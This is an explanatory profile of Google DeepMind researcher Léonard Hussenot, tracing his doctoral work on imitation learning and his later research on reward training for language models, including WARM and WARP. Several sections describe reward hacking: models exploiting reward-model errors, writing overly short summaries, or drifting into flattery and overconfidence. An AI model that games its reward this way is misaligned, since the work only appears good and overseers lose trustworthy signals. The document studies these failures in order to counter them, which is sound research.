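# Léonard Hussenot: from imitation learning research to leading Gemma post-training at Google DeepMind

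## Who is Léonard Hussenot, and what path led to Google DeepMind?

Léonard Hussenot is a machine-learning researcher who leads the post-training of Gemma at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Gemma is a family of language models, programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Google DeepMind describes them in *Gemma* as lightweight models that share their technology with Gemini, its main line of AI systems.

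A language model is first trained to predict text, but that alone doesn't teach it to respond to requests. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

Hussenot is a Senior Staff Research Scientist based in Zürich, with frequent stays in Paris, according to the personal page *Léonard Hussenot*. Hussenot describes the Gemma team's mission as putting capable models on people's own devices, where they can run quickly and privately. Hussenot also reports contributing to the post-training of many versions of Gemini and of Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. The page, read on 12 June 2026, is undated, so it may not reflect a recent change of post.

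### Reward and imitation

Hussenot came to language models from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, much as an owner trains a dog with biscuits. The reward function is the rule that scores what the system does, such as one biscuit for sitting and none for barking. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its next action, like the dog's habit of sitting when it hears "sit". In a language model, the policy chooses the next word.

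This works less well when people cannot write down what they want. Hussenot's doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), gives driving as an example. A reward function for driving well would have to weigh safety, smoothness, journey time and interactions with other road users, and designing it could take as much work as designing the driving itself. A simple score brings a different difficulty. Chess has a clear winner, but a child told only "good" after a win and "bad" after a loss could not tell which moves had mattered.

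Imitation learning can avoid both difficulties. The system learns to act from examples of expert behaviour, without a reward function, as a child might learn chess by watching a grandparent play. Hussenot's thesis covered this method and ways of combining demonstrations and rewards, mostly on simulated robots. Its introduction also mentions conversation as a task that might suit imitation, since it would be very hard to write a formula for how human an exchange sounds.

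### A doctorate inside a company

Hussenot graduated from École Polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris, in 2017 and went on to the Mathématiques-Vision-Apprentissage (MVA, "Mathematics, Vision, Learning") master's in applied mathematics at ENS Paris-Saclay. Both facts come from Underline's *Leonard Hussenot*, a short biography that accompanied conference talks during the doctorate. In it, Hussenot expressed interest in any kind of supervision that could help reinforcement learning go faster, become more robust or respect real-world constraints.

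No public source gives an official start date for the doctorate. Hussenot defended the thesis on 14 December 2022 and wrote in its acknowledgements that the work had begun "almost four years" earlier, which suggests a start in early 2019.

The doctorate was a CIFRE (*convention industrielle de formation par la recherche*), a French scheme that places doctoral students in companies. *Une aide au recrutement de doctorants en entreprise*, a July 2019 leaflet from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, de la Recherche et de l'Innovation, sets out the terms. A company established in France hires someone with a master's degree, on a permanent or three-year contract, and assigns the research for the thesis, which an academic laboratory supervises. The state pays the company €14,000 a year for three years, about 60% of the scheme's minimum gross salary at the time, €23,484. The company and the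 laboratory also sign a contract on how the research will run and who will own the results.

A CIFRE student is also an employee and can do most of the research in a company laboratory. Hussenot's company was Google, and the academic laboratory was the Lille centre of Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Hussenot names Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group, as the industrial partner, and the Underline biography places the work at Google Research in Paris.

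Judging by the publications, Hussenot's daily scientific exchange during the PhD seems to have been mainly with people at Google. Hussenot listed twelve papers in the thesis, seven that fed into its chapters and five on related subjects. Olivier Pietquin, the supervisor at Google, co-authored eleven of them, while Philippe Preux, the supervisor in Lille, co-authored none. Co-authorship is a rough measure of who did what, and it misses the advice a supervisor gives without signing a paper. Hussenot thanks Preux for making the PhD possible. Hussenot also helped build two pieces of shared research software with colleagues at Google: Acme, a framework for running reinforcement-learning experiments across many machines, and RLDS, a set of tools for recording and sharing data about how agents behave.

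CIFRE doctorates were not unusual in France, where the ministry counted 1,433 new agreements in 2017, or in Preux's group. In *other research activities*, Preux lists earlier CIFRE grants with Orange on sequential machine learning, with the advertising company Criteo, and with Renault on autonomous vehicles.

### Supervisors, jury and a change of team name

The thesis's title page lists Pietquin, of Google Research, and Preux, of Inria and the Université de Lille, as supervisors. Damien Ernst of the Université de Liège chaired the jury. The referees were Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of Inria and Emmanuel Rachelson of ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, and Martha White of the University of Alberta was the fourth examiner.

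Matthieu Geist and Olivier Bachem, both then at Google Research, are listed separately as invited members. Geist co-wrote ten of the twelve papers, and Hussenot thanks Geist for daily feedback and mentorship, but the only formal supervisors were Pietquin and Preux.

These people had worked together well before Hussenot arrived. Geist qualified to direct research at Lille in 2016 with *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*. Preux and Pietquin, then a professor at the university, sat on the jury. Imitation learning was already one of their subjects. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, connected it with the problem of working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Pietquin listed two affiliations on that paper, DeepMind in London and the Lille team SequeL.

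Hussenot's Underline biography also names SequeL as the team, while the thesis names Scool. Hussenot did not change groups. Preux, who headed SequeL from April 2006 until October 2020 and Scool from then on, describes Scool as the follow-up of SequeL from 1 November 2020. The group belongs to the computer science laboratory CRIStAL, which describes SequeL as a team of about two dozen people who studied sequential decision making under uncertainty, meaning how an agent with a goal can learn to behave well in an unfamiliar environment. Reinforcement learning is a central method for that problem.

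### The move to language models

In the conclusion of the thesis, Hussenot discussed kinds of human feedback other than demonstrations, such as rating a behaviour or saying which of two is preferable. Researchers had already begun to use such judgements in robotics and language modelling.

Language models usually learn from human preferences through a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model then trains to score well on the reward model, whose predictions stand in for people's judgments of each new answer.

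The friend will sometimes guess wrong. If the friend believes that the diner loves anything with truffle oil, a cook who seeks the friend's approval will soon pour it on everything. The ratings will rise, but the diner will stop eating. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward by exploiting its errors, without doing what was wanted.

Demonstrations can help against over-optimisation, and Olivier Pietquin, one of Hussenot's supervisors, later worked on this. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, includes a method that trains a language model to get about the same reward as human demonstrations, instead of the highest reward it can reach. The model then gains less from the reward model's mistakes. In three language tasks, the method performed about as well as carefully tuned alternatives while reducing over-optimisation.

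Exactly when Hussenot changed fields is unclear. The papers from 2022 still concern robot control, learning from recorded data and the mathematics of training. The earliest language-model paper with Hussenot's name in the main publication lists is *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, from the 2023 ACL conference. Its method trains a model with a reward that depends on whether the source text supports the summary. Such a paper takes months to write and review, so the work probably began around the time of the thesis defence, perhaps before it.

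Robert Dadashi, who co-authored nine of the twelve papers in Hussenot's list, writes in *Robert Dadashi's Homepage* that he built the RLHF part of the first version of Bard in late 2022 and early 2023. Hussenot also worked on Bard but does not say which version he started with, so Dadashi's dates may not apply to him.

The employment history has similar gaps. A CIFRE subsidy lasts three years, but Hussenot defended the thesis almost four years after starting it. Hussenot must have had some other arrangement by the end, but no public document describes it. There are also no public dates for the permanent post at Google, the move to Zürich or the start of the Gemma role. The step from Google Brain to Google DeepMind is easier to explain, because Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 and the staff of both came under the new name.

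### The collaborators

Hussenot has written nearly all his work with others. His page on the bibliography database CSAuthors, *Léonard Hussenot*, lists at least 26 papers between 2019 and 2024. He worked with many of the same co-authors before and after changing field. The table below compares the twelve papers listed in the thesis with six later ones about training generative models on rewards: the summarisation paper, *MusicRL* (on music generation), *Conditional Language Policy*, and *WARM*, *WARP* and *BOND*, three methods for making reward training more dependable. The author lists come from the thesis, ML Anthology's *Hussenot, Leonard* and the publication list of Ferret, a colleague from the Lille team. The table omits technical reports on Gemma and Gemini, which have very long author lists.

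| Collaborator | First joint paper, with date | Of the 12 papers in the thesis | Of the 6 later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier Pietquin | *CopyCAT*, 2020 | 11 | 2 |
| Matthieu Geist | *CopyCAT*, 2020 | 10 | 2 |
| Robert Dadashi | *Show Me the Way*, 2020 | 9 | 4 |
| Olivier Bachem | *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*, 2020 | 4 | 6 |
| Johan Ferret | *Acme*, 2022 | 1 | 5 |
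| Alexandre Ramé | *WARM*, 2024 | 0 | 4 |

Everyone in the table except Ramé worked with Hussenot first on reinforcement learning and later on language models. All five co-authored the 2023 summarisation paper with Hussenot, so the change of field looks more like a group's move than one person's decision. Pietquin and Geist were on almost every paper of the doctoral years, but they appear together on only two of the later six, the summarisation and music papers. Bachem, an occasional co-author before the defence, is on all six. Ramé first appears in these lists in 2024, as lead author of *WARM*.

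Ferret's career most closely resembles Hussenot's. Ferret also wrote a doctoral thesis between Google Brain and Inria Lille, with Pietquin and Preux as advisers and Geist as a collaborator. Ferret became a research scientist at Google DeepMind and has contributed to Bard, Gemini and Gemma. Ferret's thesis was on a different subject from Hussenot's: credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions deserve credit for a result. A child who hears only "good" or "bad" after a game of chess faces the same problem.

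Dadashi is, like Hussenot, a Senior Staff Research Scientist, and works in Google DeepMind's Paris team. Dadashi gives the group's most precise dates for the change of subject: fundamental research on reinforcement and imitation learning from 2019 to 2022, already including some work on human feedback, then Bard, then Gemma from late 2023. Dadashi also reports leading the post-training of Gemma, and names Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n. Dadashi's page listed this role in March 2026 and Hussenot's listed it in June, so they may share the job, or one may have taken over from the other. Neither has publicly explained how they divide the work. Their names appear side by side in the author list that Mila, a Montreal research institute, gives for the Gemma 3 report.

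## What did the doctoral research show about learning from demonstrations?

Hussenot's thesis starts from the problem in the driving example, that a reward function is seldom "precisely aligned with what we expect the agent to do", where the agent is the system being trained. Demonstrations help get around this problem, but Hussenot argues in the introduction that even an imperfect one also carries information about how to do a task and which limits to respect. For example, a programmer can reward a robot for winning at a sport in one line of code, but nobody has a formula for fair play, and Hussenot considers demonstrating it "arguably the only way" to teach it to the robot.

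The experiments were more modest than that. Simulated bodies learned to hop and run, and simulated hands learned to open doors and hammer nails.

### Learning to fool a discriminator

The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what the expert did in each situation. Its weakness is that errors accumulate. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where its next mistake is likely to be larger.

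Adversarial imitation learning deals with this by letting the agent practise. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability, D, that the agent's behaviour in each situation came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it learns to act in ways that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator also keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so the reward keeps changing.

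Researchers had proposed many variants of this scheme but had seldom compared them under equal conditions. Hussenot shared lead authorship of *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) with two colleagues. The team put more than 50 of these variants' design choices into a single program. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, mostly with random combinations of settings, and scored them with each task's true reward.

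Some of the results make practitioners' work simpler. A discriminator that memorises the demonstrations gives poor guidance, and researchers had developed special techniques to prevent this. Dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often worked about as well.

A common formula for converting D into a reward is −ln(1 − D), which gives 2.3 when D is 0.9 and 0.1 when D is 0.1. The reward is never negative, so each extra step adds to the agent's total. In a task that ends when the robot falls over, an agent can therefore collect plenty of reward by staying upright, whether or not it moves like the expert. On such tasks, the formula did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when the team applied an existing correction for differences in episode length. Orsini and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent success at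 imitation had come from the bias toward longer episodes.

Their most awkward finding for the field was about where demonstrations come from. Researchers usually produce them by training another agent on the true reward, which is much cheaper than recording people. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, the team had demonstrations of both kinds, and the best settings differed:

| Design choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
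|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the situations | Usually helped | Hurt |
| Guarding the discriminator against memorising | Less important | More important |

People are harder to copy partly because someone who pauses to think does nothing for a while and then acts, so the same situation appears in the data with two different responses. The human demonstrators also stopped when they judged the task finished, whereas the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The agent may therefore have been unable to match the demonstrations perfectly.

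That might explain the difference in reward formulas. If the agent does something that looks nothing like the expert, D might fall to 0.001. Under ln D − ln(1 − D), the agent's reward is then about −6.9, and it keeps falling without limit as D approaches zero. Under −ln(1 − D), the reward is just above zero. The team suspected that the milder formula suits an agent that cannot avoid some mismatch. They cautioned that two tasks are too few for general conclusions, but the results do show that settings chosen on synthetic data can be wrong for human data.

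### Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning

Adversarial training is also unstable, since each network has to learn while the other changes. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in the same set-up, and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL), by Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), did away with the discriminator and measured directly how far the agent's behaviour was from the expert's. It used the Wasserstein distance, which mathematicians often explain with earth-moving. Each moment of the expert's behaviour is a hole in the ground, each moment of the agent's is a pile of earth, and the piles together exactly fill the holes. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move the earth into the holes, where work is the amount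 of earth multiplied by how far it travels.

Finding the plan that moves the earth the shortest total distance requires knowing where all the piles are. An agent in the middle of a task has produced only some of them, so it would have to wait until the end for any reward. PWIL instead uses a greedy plan. It moves each pile, as soon as it appears, to the nearest hole that still has room, and if that hole fills up, it moves the remaining earth to the next nearest. Because the greedy plan is one of the permitted plans, its total can't be lower than the best plan's. That total is therefore an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, so an agent that makes the bound small also makes the distance small.

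An example with two points each for the expert and the agent shows the difference. Suppose the expert visited positions 0 and 3 on a line, and the agent visits 1.4 and then −1. Each point carries half of its side's total weight.

- The greedy plan sends the pile at 1.4 to the hole at 0, which is 1.4 away, because the hole at 3 is 1.6 away. When the pile at −1 appears, the hole at 0 is full, and the earth has to travel 4 to reach the hole at 3. The cost is (1.4 + 4)/2 = 2.7.
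- The best plan sends 1.4 to 3 and −1 to 0, at a cost of (1.6 + 1)/2 = 1.3. Nobody could have known this before the second pile appeared.

The greedy cost is about twice the true distance here. In the team's experiments on simulated bodies, the two were close.

The last step turns the cost of each move into a reward:

rᵢ = α · exp(−β · T · cᵢ / √(|S| + |A|))

Here cᵢ is the cost of placing the earth from step i, and T is the number of steps in the episode. |S| and |A| are how many numbers describe a situation and an action, and including them means the same settings can work for simple and complicated bodies. The constant α is the reward when the cost is zero, and β sets how fast the reward falls toward zero as the cost rises.

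In the example, with α = 5, β = 1 and only a position to describe, the reward is about 1.2 for the first step and about 0.09 for the second. The second position was nearer to an expert point than the first was, but the agent had already used up that point. Holes fill by design, because otherwise an agent could collect rewards repeatedly by lingering around one easy part of the demonstration. When Dadashi and colleagues tried holes of unlimited size, performance dropped significantly on three of their tasks.

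They tested PWIL on six simulated bodies with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, and for five of the six they kept only one in every 20 steps of each demonstration. The standout result was on Humanoid, a simulated human figure, where agents trained on a single thinned-out demonstration averaged more than 7,000 points, which means they ran. Other researchers had considered the task solved at 5,000 points, which an agent can score by standing.

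PWIL outperformed DAC, a leading adversarial method, on four of the six tasks, matched it on one and did worse on one. DAC needed less practice on three of the tasks, but Dadashi and colleagues argued that the usual comparison leaves out the large amount of practice needed to tune DAC's discriminator, while PWIL's reward has only two constants to set.

The method requires someone to supply a sensible way to measure the distance between two moments of behaviour. The team scaled each measurement by how much it varied in the demonstrations, and results fell significantly on every task but one without that scaling. Distance is even harder to measure in video, because comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor way to tell whether a hand is any nearer to opening a door. For a door-opening test, the team trained a network on 25 human demonstrations to place corresponding moments from different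 videos close together. Using distances from that network, the agent learned to open the door consistently.

PWIL is now an established baseline for newer methods, including the one in *FOCUS* (2026). The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PWIL avoids adversarial training, but its reward depends on what the agent did earlier in the episode. Adversarial imitation has also kept developing. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), agents trained on a learned reward matched or outperformed agents trained on a human-designed one.

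### Choosing settings without a reward

Every method described so far has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as how fast a network learns. Researchers usually choose them by training many agents and keeping the one that earns the most true reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) objected that this makes no sense for imitation, because anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly.

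So the team looked for substitutes. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks, using behavioural cloning, an adversarial method and PWIL. Then they simulated a practitioner who tries 25 combinations of settings and keeps the agent that looks best on some measure available without a reward. They checked how much true reward that agent earned only after it was chosen. They repeated the simulation 100 times for each measure.

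| Substitute measure | What it compares | How well it chose |
|---|---|---|
| State divergence | The situations the agent gets into and those in the demonstrations, by Wasserstein distance | Best for all three methods |
| Action error | The agent's actions and the expert's, in the situations the expert faced | Worse, though it reached at least 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| Random network distillation | How familiar the agent's situations are to a network trained on the demonstrations | Well on moving bodies, less well on hand tasks |
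| Imitation return | The reward that the imitation method itself produces | Usually worst |

Action error doesn't measure where the agent's own mistakes lead. The imitation return fails for the adversarial method because the discriminator keeps changing, so high scores from different training runs aren't comparable.

Using state divergence to choose both the method and its settings produced agents about as good as the demonstrator, but the same experiments cast doubt on many published scores. On the hand tasks, each of the three methods looked much better when the team chose its settings by true reward than when they used a substitute. Some agents chosen by true reward even beat the expert they were supposed to copy. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the selection, which leaks information about the reward.

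They also tried borrowing settings from tasks that have a reward. Borrowing from several tasks worked better than borrowing from one, but even settings tuned on all the other tasks in the same family did worse than settings chosen by state divergence on the task itself. Borrowing from a single task could fail badly. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert, settings tuned on a one-legged hopping robot and reused for opening a door scored 1.01 with behavioural cloning, but 0.08 with the adversarial method and 0.03 with PWIL.

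This qualifies the claim that PWIL is easy to tune. Its reward has two constants, but the reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximises the reward has many more settings. The team also suspected that the greedy upper bound, which was close to the true distance on locomotion tasks, was loose on the hand tasks.

All the demonstrations in this study came from trained agents. Given what Orsini and colleagues found about human data, it is uncertain whether selecting by state divergence would work as well with a human expert. The wider problem is also still open. *RACE* (2026), which cites the 2021 study, addresses how to choose among saved versions of a robot's policy without running any of them.

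### Combining demonstrations with a reward

In the second part of the thesis, the agent knows the goal but may take far too long to find it by chance. Programmers often add an exploration bonus, typically a small reward for visiting somewhere new. In *Show me the Way*, Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020) instead learned the bonus from demonstrations, reasoning that people don't explore everything and choose where to go for better reasons than novelty.

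The method trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action from everything that has happened so far. It treats the network's score for an action as the action's long-term value. It then subtracts the discounted value of what comes next, which leaves the immediate reward that would make the action worthwhile. Subtracting the known task reward from this gives the bonus, which a second network learns to predict in new situations.

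The test was a small grid with five keys and five doors, where only one of the keys opened one of the doors. Agents lost a point for every action except waiting and gained 100 for success. An ordinary agent soon learned to stand still. With the bonus learned from demonstrations, agents solved ten new grids much faster than agents with a bonus for novelty. The bonus was also lower when an agent broke the demonstrator's habits, such as grabbing only where there was a key, which the team treated as a stand-in for a safety rule. But the demonstrator was a short program that tried keys and doors in a fixed order. The team did not test the method on human exploration, for which they said suitable data hardly existed.

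The other method, AQuaDem, did use human data. In *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that reinforcement learning is easier when an agent chooses from a small set of actions. A robot hand has at least 24 controls, and even if each had only two positions, the agent would have about 16 million combinations to choose from.

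AQuaDem uses human demonstrations to learn a set of candidate actions for each situation. During training it mainly adjusts whichever candidate is closest to the person's action, so different candidates can come to represent different habits. If people sometimes go up and sometimes go right, the set can include both, whereas behavioural cloning tends to average them into a diagonal that nobody took. The agent then learns by ordinary trial and error which candidate to pick. In the hand experiments, it had ten candidates to choose from in each situation.

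With 25 human demonstrations per task, AQuaDem reached high success rates at opening a door, turning a pen and hammering a nail. It clearly outperformed a standard method given the same demonstrations. Its limit is that an agent cannot choose a good action that the menu leaves out. The fourth task was to move a ball to a target, with both in new places each time. AQuaDem did poorly on it until the team tuned it for that task alone and gave it more practice, and even then it succeeded only about half the time.

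The door task also provides some of the best evidence for Hussenot's argument that demonstrations convey how to do something. Agents trained by the standard methods earned more reward there than AQuaDem's, but by slapping the handle and yanking the door back. AQuaDem's agents opened it more as a person would. Opening a door this way is still very different from playing fair, which none of the experiments tested.

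In the conclusion of the thesis, Hussenot named three obstacles to training agents on human demonstrations and preferences at scale. First, researchers needed large, safe systems for collecting human data, and the recording tool that Hussenot's team had released could not yet pass feedback to an agent while it learned. Second, they had to work out how to combine demonstrations, ratings, preferences and spoken or written comments, which most projects used one at a time. Third, they had to keep such agents safe and fair. Although the thesis aimed to make agents more human-like, Hussenot warned that human feedback could also introduce "unexpected biases and potential flaws".

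## How did Hussenot and colleagues try to make reward training of language models more reliable?

In Hussenot's first paper on language models, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop a summarising model from adding facts that its source doesn't contain. Good classifiers already existed for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, so the team used one as the reward and trained the model without human ratings.

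They started with a model that had learned to summarise BBC news articles from examples. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a summary and the classifier estimated the probability that the article supported it. The reward was the logarithm of that probability, so a summary rated at 0.9 received about −0.1 and one rated at 0.1 received about −2.3.

On its own, this reward would be easy to exploit, because a summary that says almost nothing is seldom wrong. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. KL divergence measures the drift:

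KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over texts y written by π

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the original. Suppose the original is equally likely to choose either of two summaries. If the trained model picks the first one 90% of the time, the KL is about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 99% it is about 0.64, and if the model hasn't changed, it is zero. One version of the method gave the entailment reward 90% of the weight and the penalty 10%. A more cautious version split the weight 80 to 20.

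With the lighter penalty and a model of 11 billion parameters, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters were much stricter, finding 56.6% of the summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%. They also judged the summaries more relevant and more concise.

The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% shows that training can't remove errors the classifier misses. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries they saw from the best model. In 28 of those, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, hacked the reward by writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries.

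*MusicRL* (2024) applied the same approach to music, using automatic scores for sound quality and for how well a piece matched its written description. Listeners preferred the resulting music to the original model's 83% of the time.

### Averaging reward models

No ready-made classifier exists for most of what people want from an assistant, so developers have to train a reward model on human comparisons. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons why relying on a single reward model makes reward hacking more likely.

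One problem with reward training is that the reward model learns from a fixed collection of texts, while the policy keeps changing. The policy soon writes texts unlike any in the collection, which the reward model scores less reliably. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards whichever texts the reward model overrates.

The comparisons are also noisy. Tired or confused labellers fall back on simple signs of quality, such as length, bullet points or politeness. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

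A common remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, but then every one of them has to score every text. WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the networks themselves:

1. Start all the reward models from the same pre-trained language model.
2. Train M of them on the same comparisons, with the data in different orders and with slightly different settings.
3. Average their parameters, φ, one by one, and use the resulting single network as the reward.

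φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the trained networks' parameters works because their shared starting point keeps them close enough that networks with parameters between theirs also perform well. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce one that performs poorly.

As a toy example, suppose two reward models each have one weight for accuracy and one for exclamation marks. Their weights are (1.0, 0.6) and (1.0, −0.4), so both reward accuracy, but by chance one learned to reward exclamation marks and the other to penalize them. Averaging the weights gives (1.0, 0.1), which preserves the shared weight on accuracy and nearly cancels the weight on exclamation marks.

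The model in this example is linear, so averaging weights gives the same result as averaging scores. A text with features (2, 1) gets 2.6 from the first model and 1.6 from the second, an average of 2.1, and the averaged weights also give it 2.1. The claimed advantage of averaging weights requires a network with at least two layers, where one layer detects a feature and the next uses it. Suppose only a fifth of the runs learn some quirk. Averaging scores leaves the quirk with 0.2 of its full influence, while averaging weights multiplies its influence by 0.2 in each of the two layers, leaving 0.04. In general, a feature that a run learns with probability p keeps a share p of its influence under score averaging and p² under weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues derived this for a very simplified network and an unlimited number of runs.

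This matters for noisy labels because a network usually has to memorise a wrong label through some accidental detail, and different runs memorise different details. To test this, the team swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model matched the wrong labels less often than the score-averaged one and did better on kinds of summaries it wasn't trained on, though the differences in accuracy were small. In the parallel test with clean labels, every model and every average scored about 76% on new kinds of summaries.

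The effects on the trained policies were larger. The policies summarised Reddit posts, and a large language model imitating human preferences judged the summaries. A policy trained with six averaged reward models beat the policy from before reinforcement learning 99.8% of the time, and beat a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. When the team used WARM only to pick the best of many summaries, the chosen summary beat a random one up to 92.5% of the time.

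Hussenot and colleagues used a separate, larger reward model to check for reward hacking. Its scores for each policy rose during training and then collapsed, but averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed it longer than averaging six but did not produce a higher peak score, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

The main weakness of these results is that the language model used as the judge had also produced the labels that the reward models learned from, so the win rates can't reveal mistakes it makes consistently. The comparison with score averaging was also uneven, because the team averaged the scores of only two models to save computing. When WARM also used only two models, it still performed better.

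### Biases that every reward model shares

The main objection to WARM is that averaging keeps whatever the runs have in common, including their mistakes, however many runs there are. In the toy example, the weight stays at 1.0 because both runs learned it, and it would also stay there if it stood for length instead of accuracy. The p² argument even suggests that averaging could make matters worse, because a bias that every run learns keeps its full influence while a subtle virtue that few runs learn loses nearly all of its influence.

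Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mostly on a summary's length, WARM will probably do the same, and other methods may be needed. They also note that, unlike averaging scores, WARM can't combine networks with different designs or use disagreement between reward models as a warning. They add that WARM improves only the reward and doesn't address the other problems of RLHF.

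Later research suggests that shared biases are a real problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, report that reward models still often reward length and an overly agreeable tone. They list WARM among the existing remedies but don't test it. Their own remedy checks how well a program can reconstruct the user's request from the answer, on the theory that padding and flattery carry little information about what the user asked. Adding this signal raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 on a standard test from 83.2% to 86.8%.

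Removing a known bias directly can also backfire. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments), but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. This is probably because penalizing length also discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score poorly.

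Ordinary tests would not catch this, as Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the score uses the true reward. Detecting the difference requires training a policy, or at least selecting answers, with the corrected reward and then measuring several traits of the output. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to establish success. They also re-examined a 2025 correction for length bias, by Huang and colleagues, on five reward models. Across all answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the models now tended to give shorter ones higher rewards, and in three of those the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

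*Reward Bias Substitution* did not test weight averaging. By that paper's standard, it was right to evaluate WARM on trained policies and not only on the reward model's accuracy. But WARM's main results measure overall preference, which can improve while a trait such as overconfidence gets worse.

### Averaging policies

Five months after WARM, the group applied weight averaging to the language model itself in *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024). A strong KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which preserves its existing knowledge and limits reward hacking, but also prevents it from reaching a high reward. The group wanted more reward at any given KL divergence from the starting point.

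The method averages weights in three places.

The KL penalty normally measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed starting model, called the anchor. WARP instead uses a running average of the policy's own past weights as the anchor. After every training step, the anchor keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the current policy. This holds the policy close to the starting model at first and lets it move further away later. In tests on Gemma 7B, policies with a fixed anchor stopped improving early, while those trained without a penalty reached a KL of 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely by hacking the reward. The moving anchor gave a better trade-off between reward and KL overall, although a fixed anchor with a weak penalty could match it while the KL was still low.

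The team trains two or more policies separately, each with its own anchor, and uses spherical interpolation to merge the changes that training made to them. These changes are almost at right angles to each other, so plain averaging would shrink them and pull the merged model back towards the start. For example, the average of two perpendicular changes of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. Spherical interpolation moves along the arc between them, which keeps the length at 1. The merged policy got a higher reward than either of the policies it combined, at a slightly higher KL.

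**Interpolation back towards the start.** WARP then deliberately moves the merged model most of the way back:

θ_new = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

η was usually 0.3, so the new model keeps 30% of the change. Keeping only part of it makes sense because the KL falls faster than the reward as the change shrinks. The next round starts from this new model.

More rounds gave more reward for the same KL, with diminishing returns. Since the reward model is reliable only near the starting point, the team also compared the answers side by side with those of two open-weight models from the French company Mistral. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better, with matching negative scores if it was worse.

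| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, the earlier release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gains are modest and stop after the third round. Each round also requires more computing because it trains at least two policies, and the table doesn't include a single policy given the same total amount of training. Ramé and colleagues see this as a useful way to turn extra computing into better post-training, and point out that the finished model is no slower to run. On school mathematics problems, WARP scored 66.8% against 55.6% for Gemma 7B 1.1. On a broad test of knowledge, the difference was about one point.

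Researchers still cite both averaging methods, WARM and WARP, for instance in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which is about controlling code-writing models through their weights. But a citation doesn't mean a method has been tested, and the strongest evidence for both still comes from the group that developed them.

### Learning from the best of N

The third method starts from best-of-N sampling, which needs no training. A language model writes N answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

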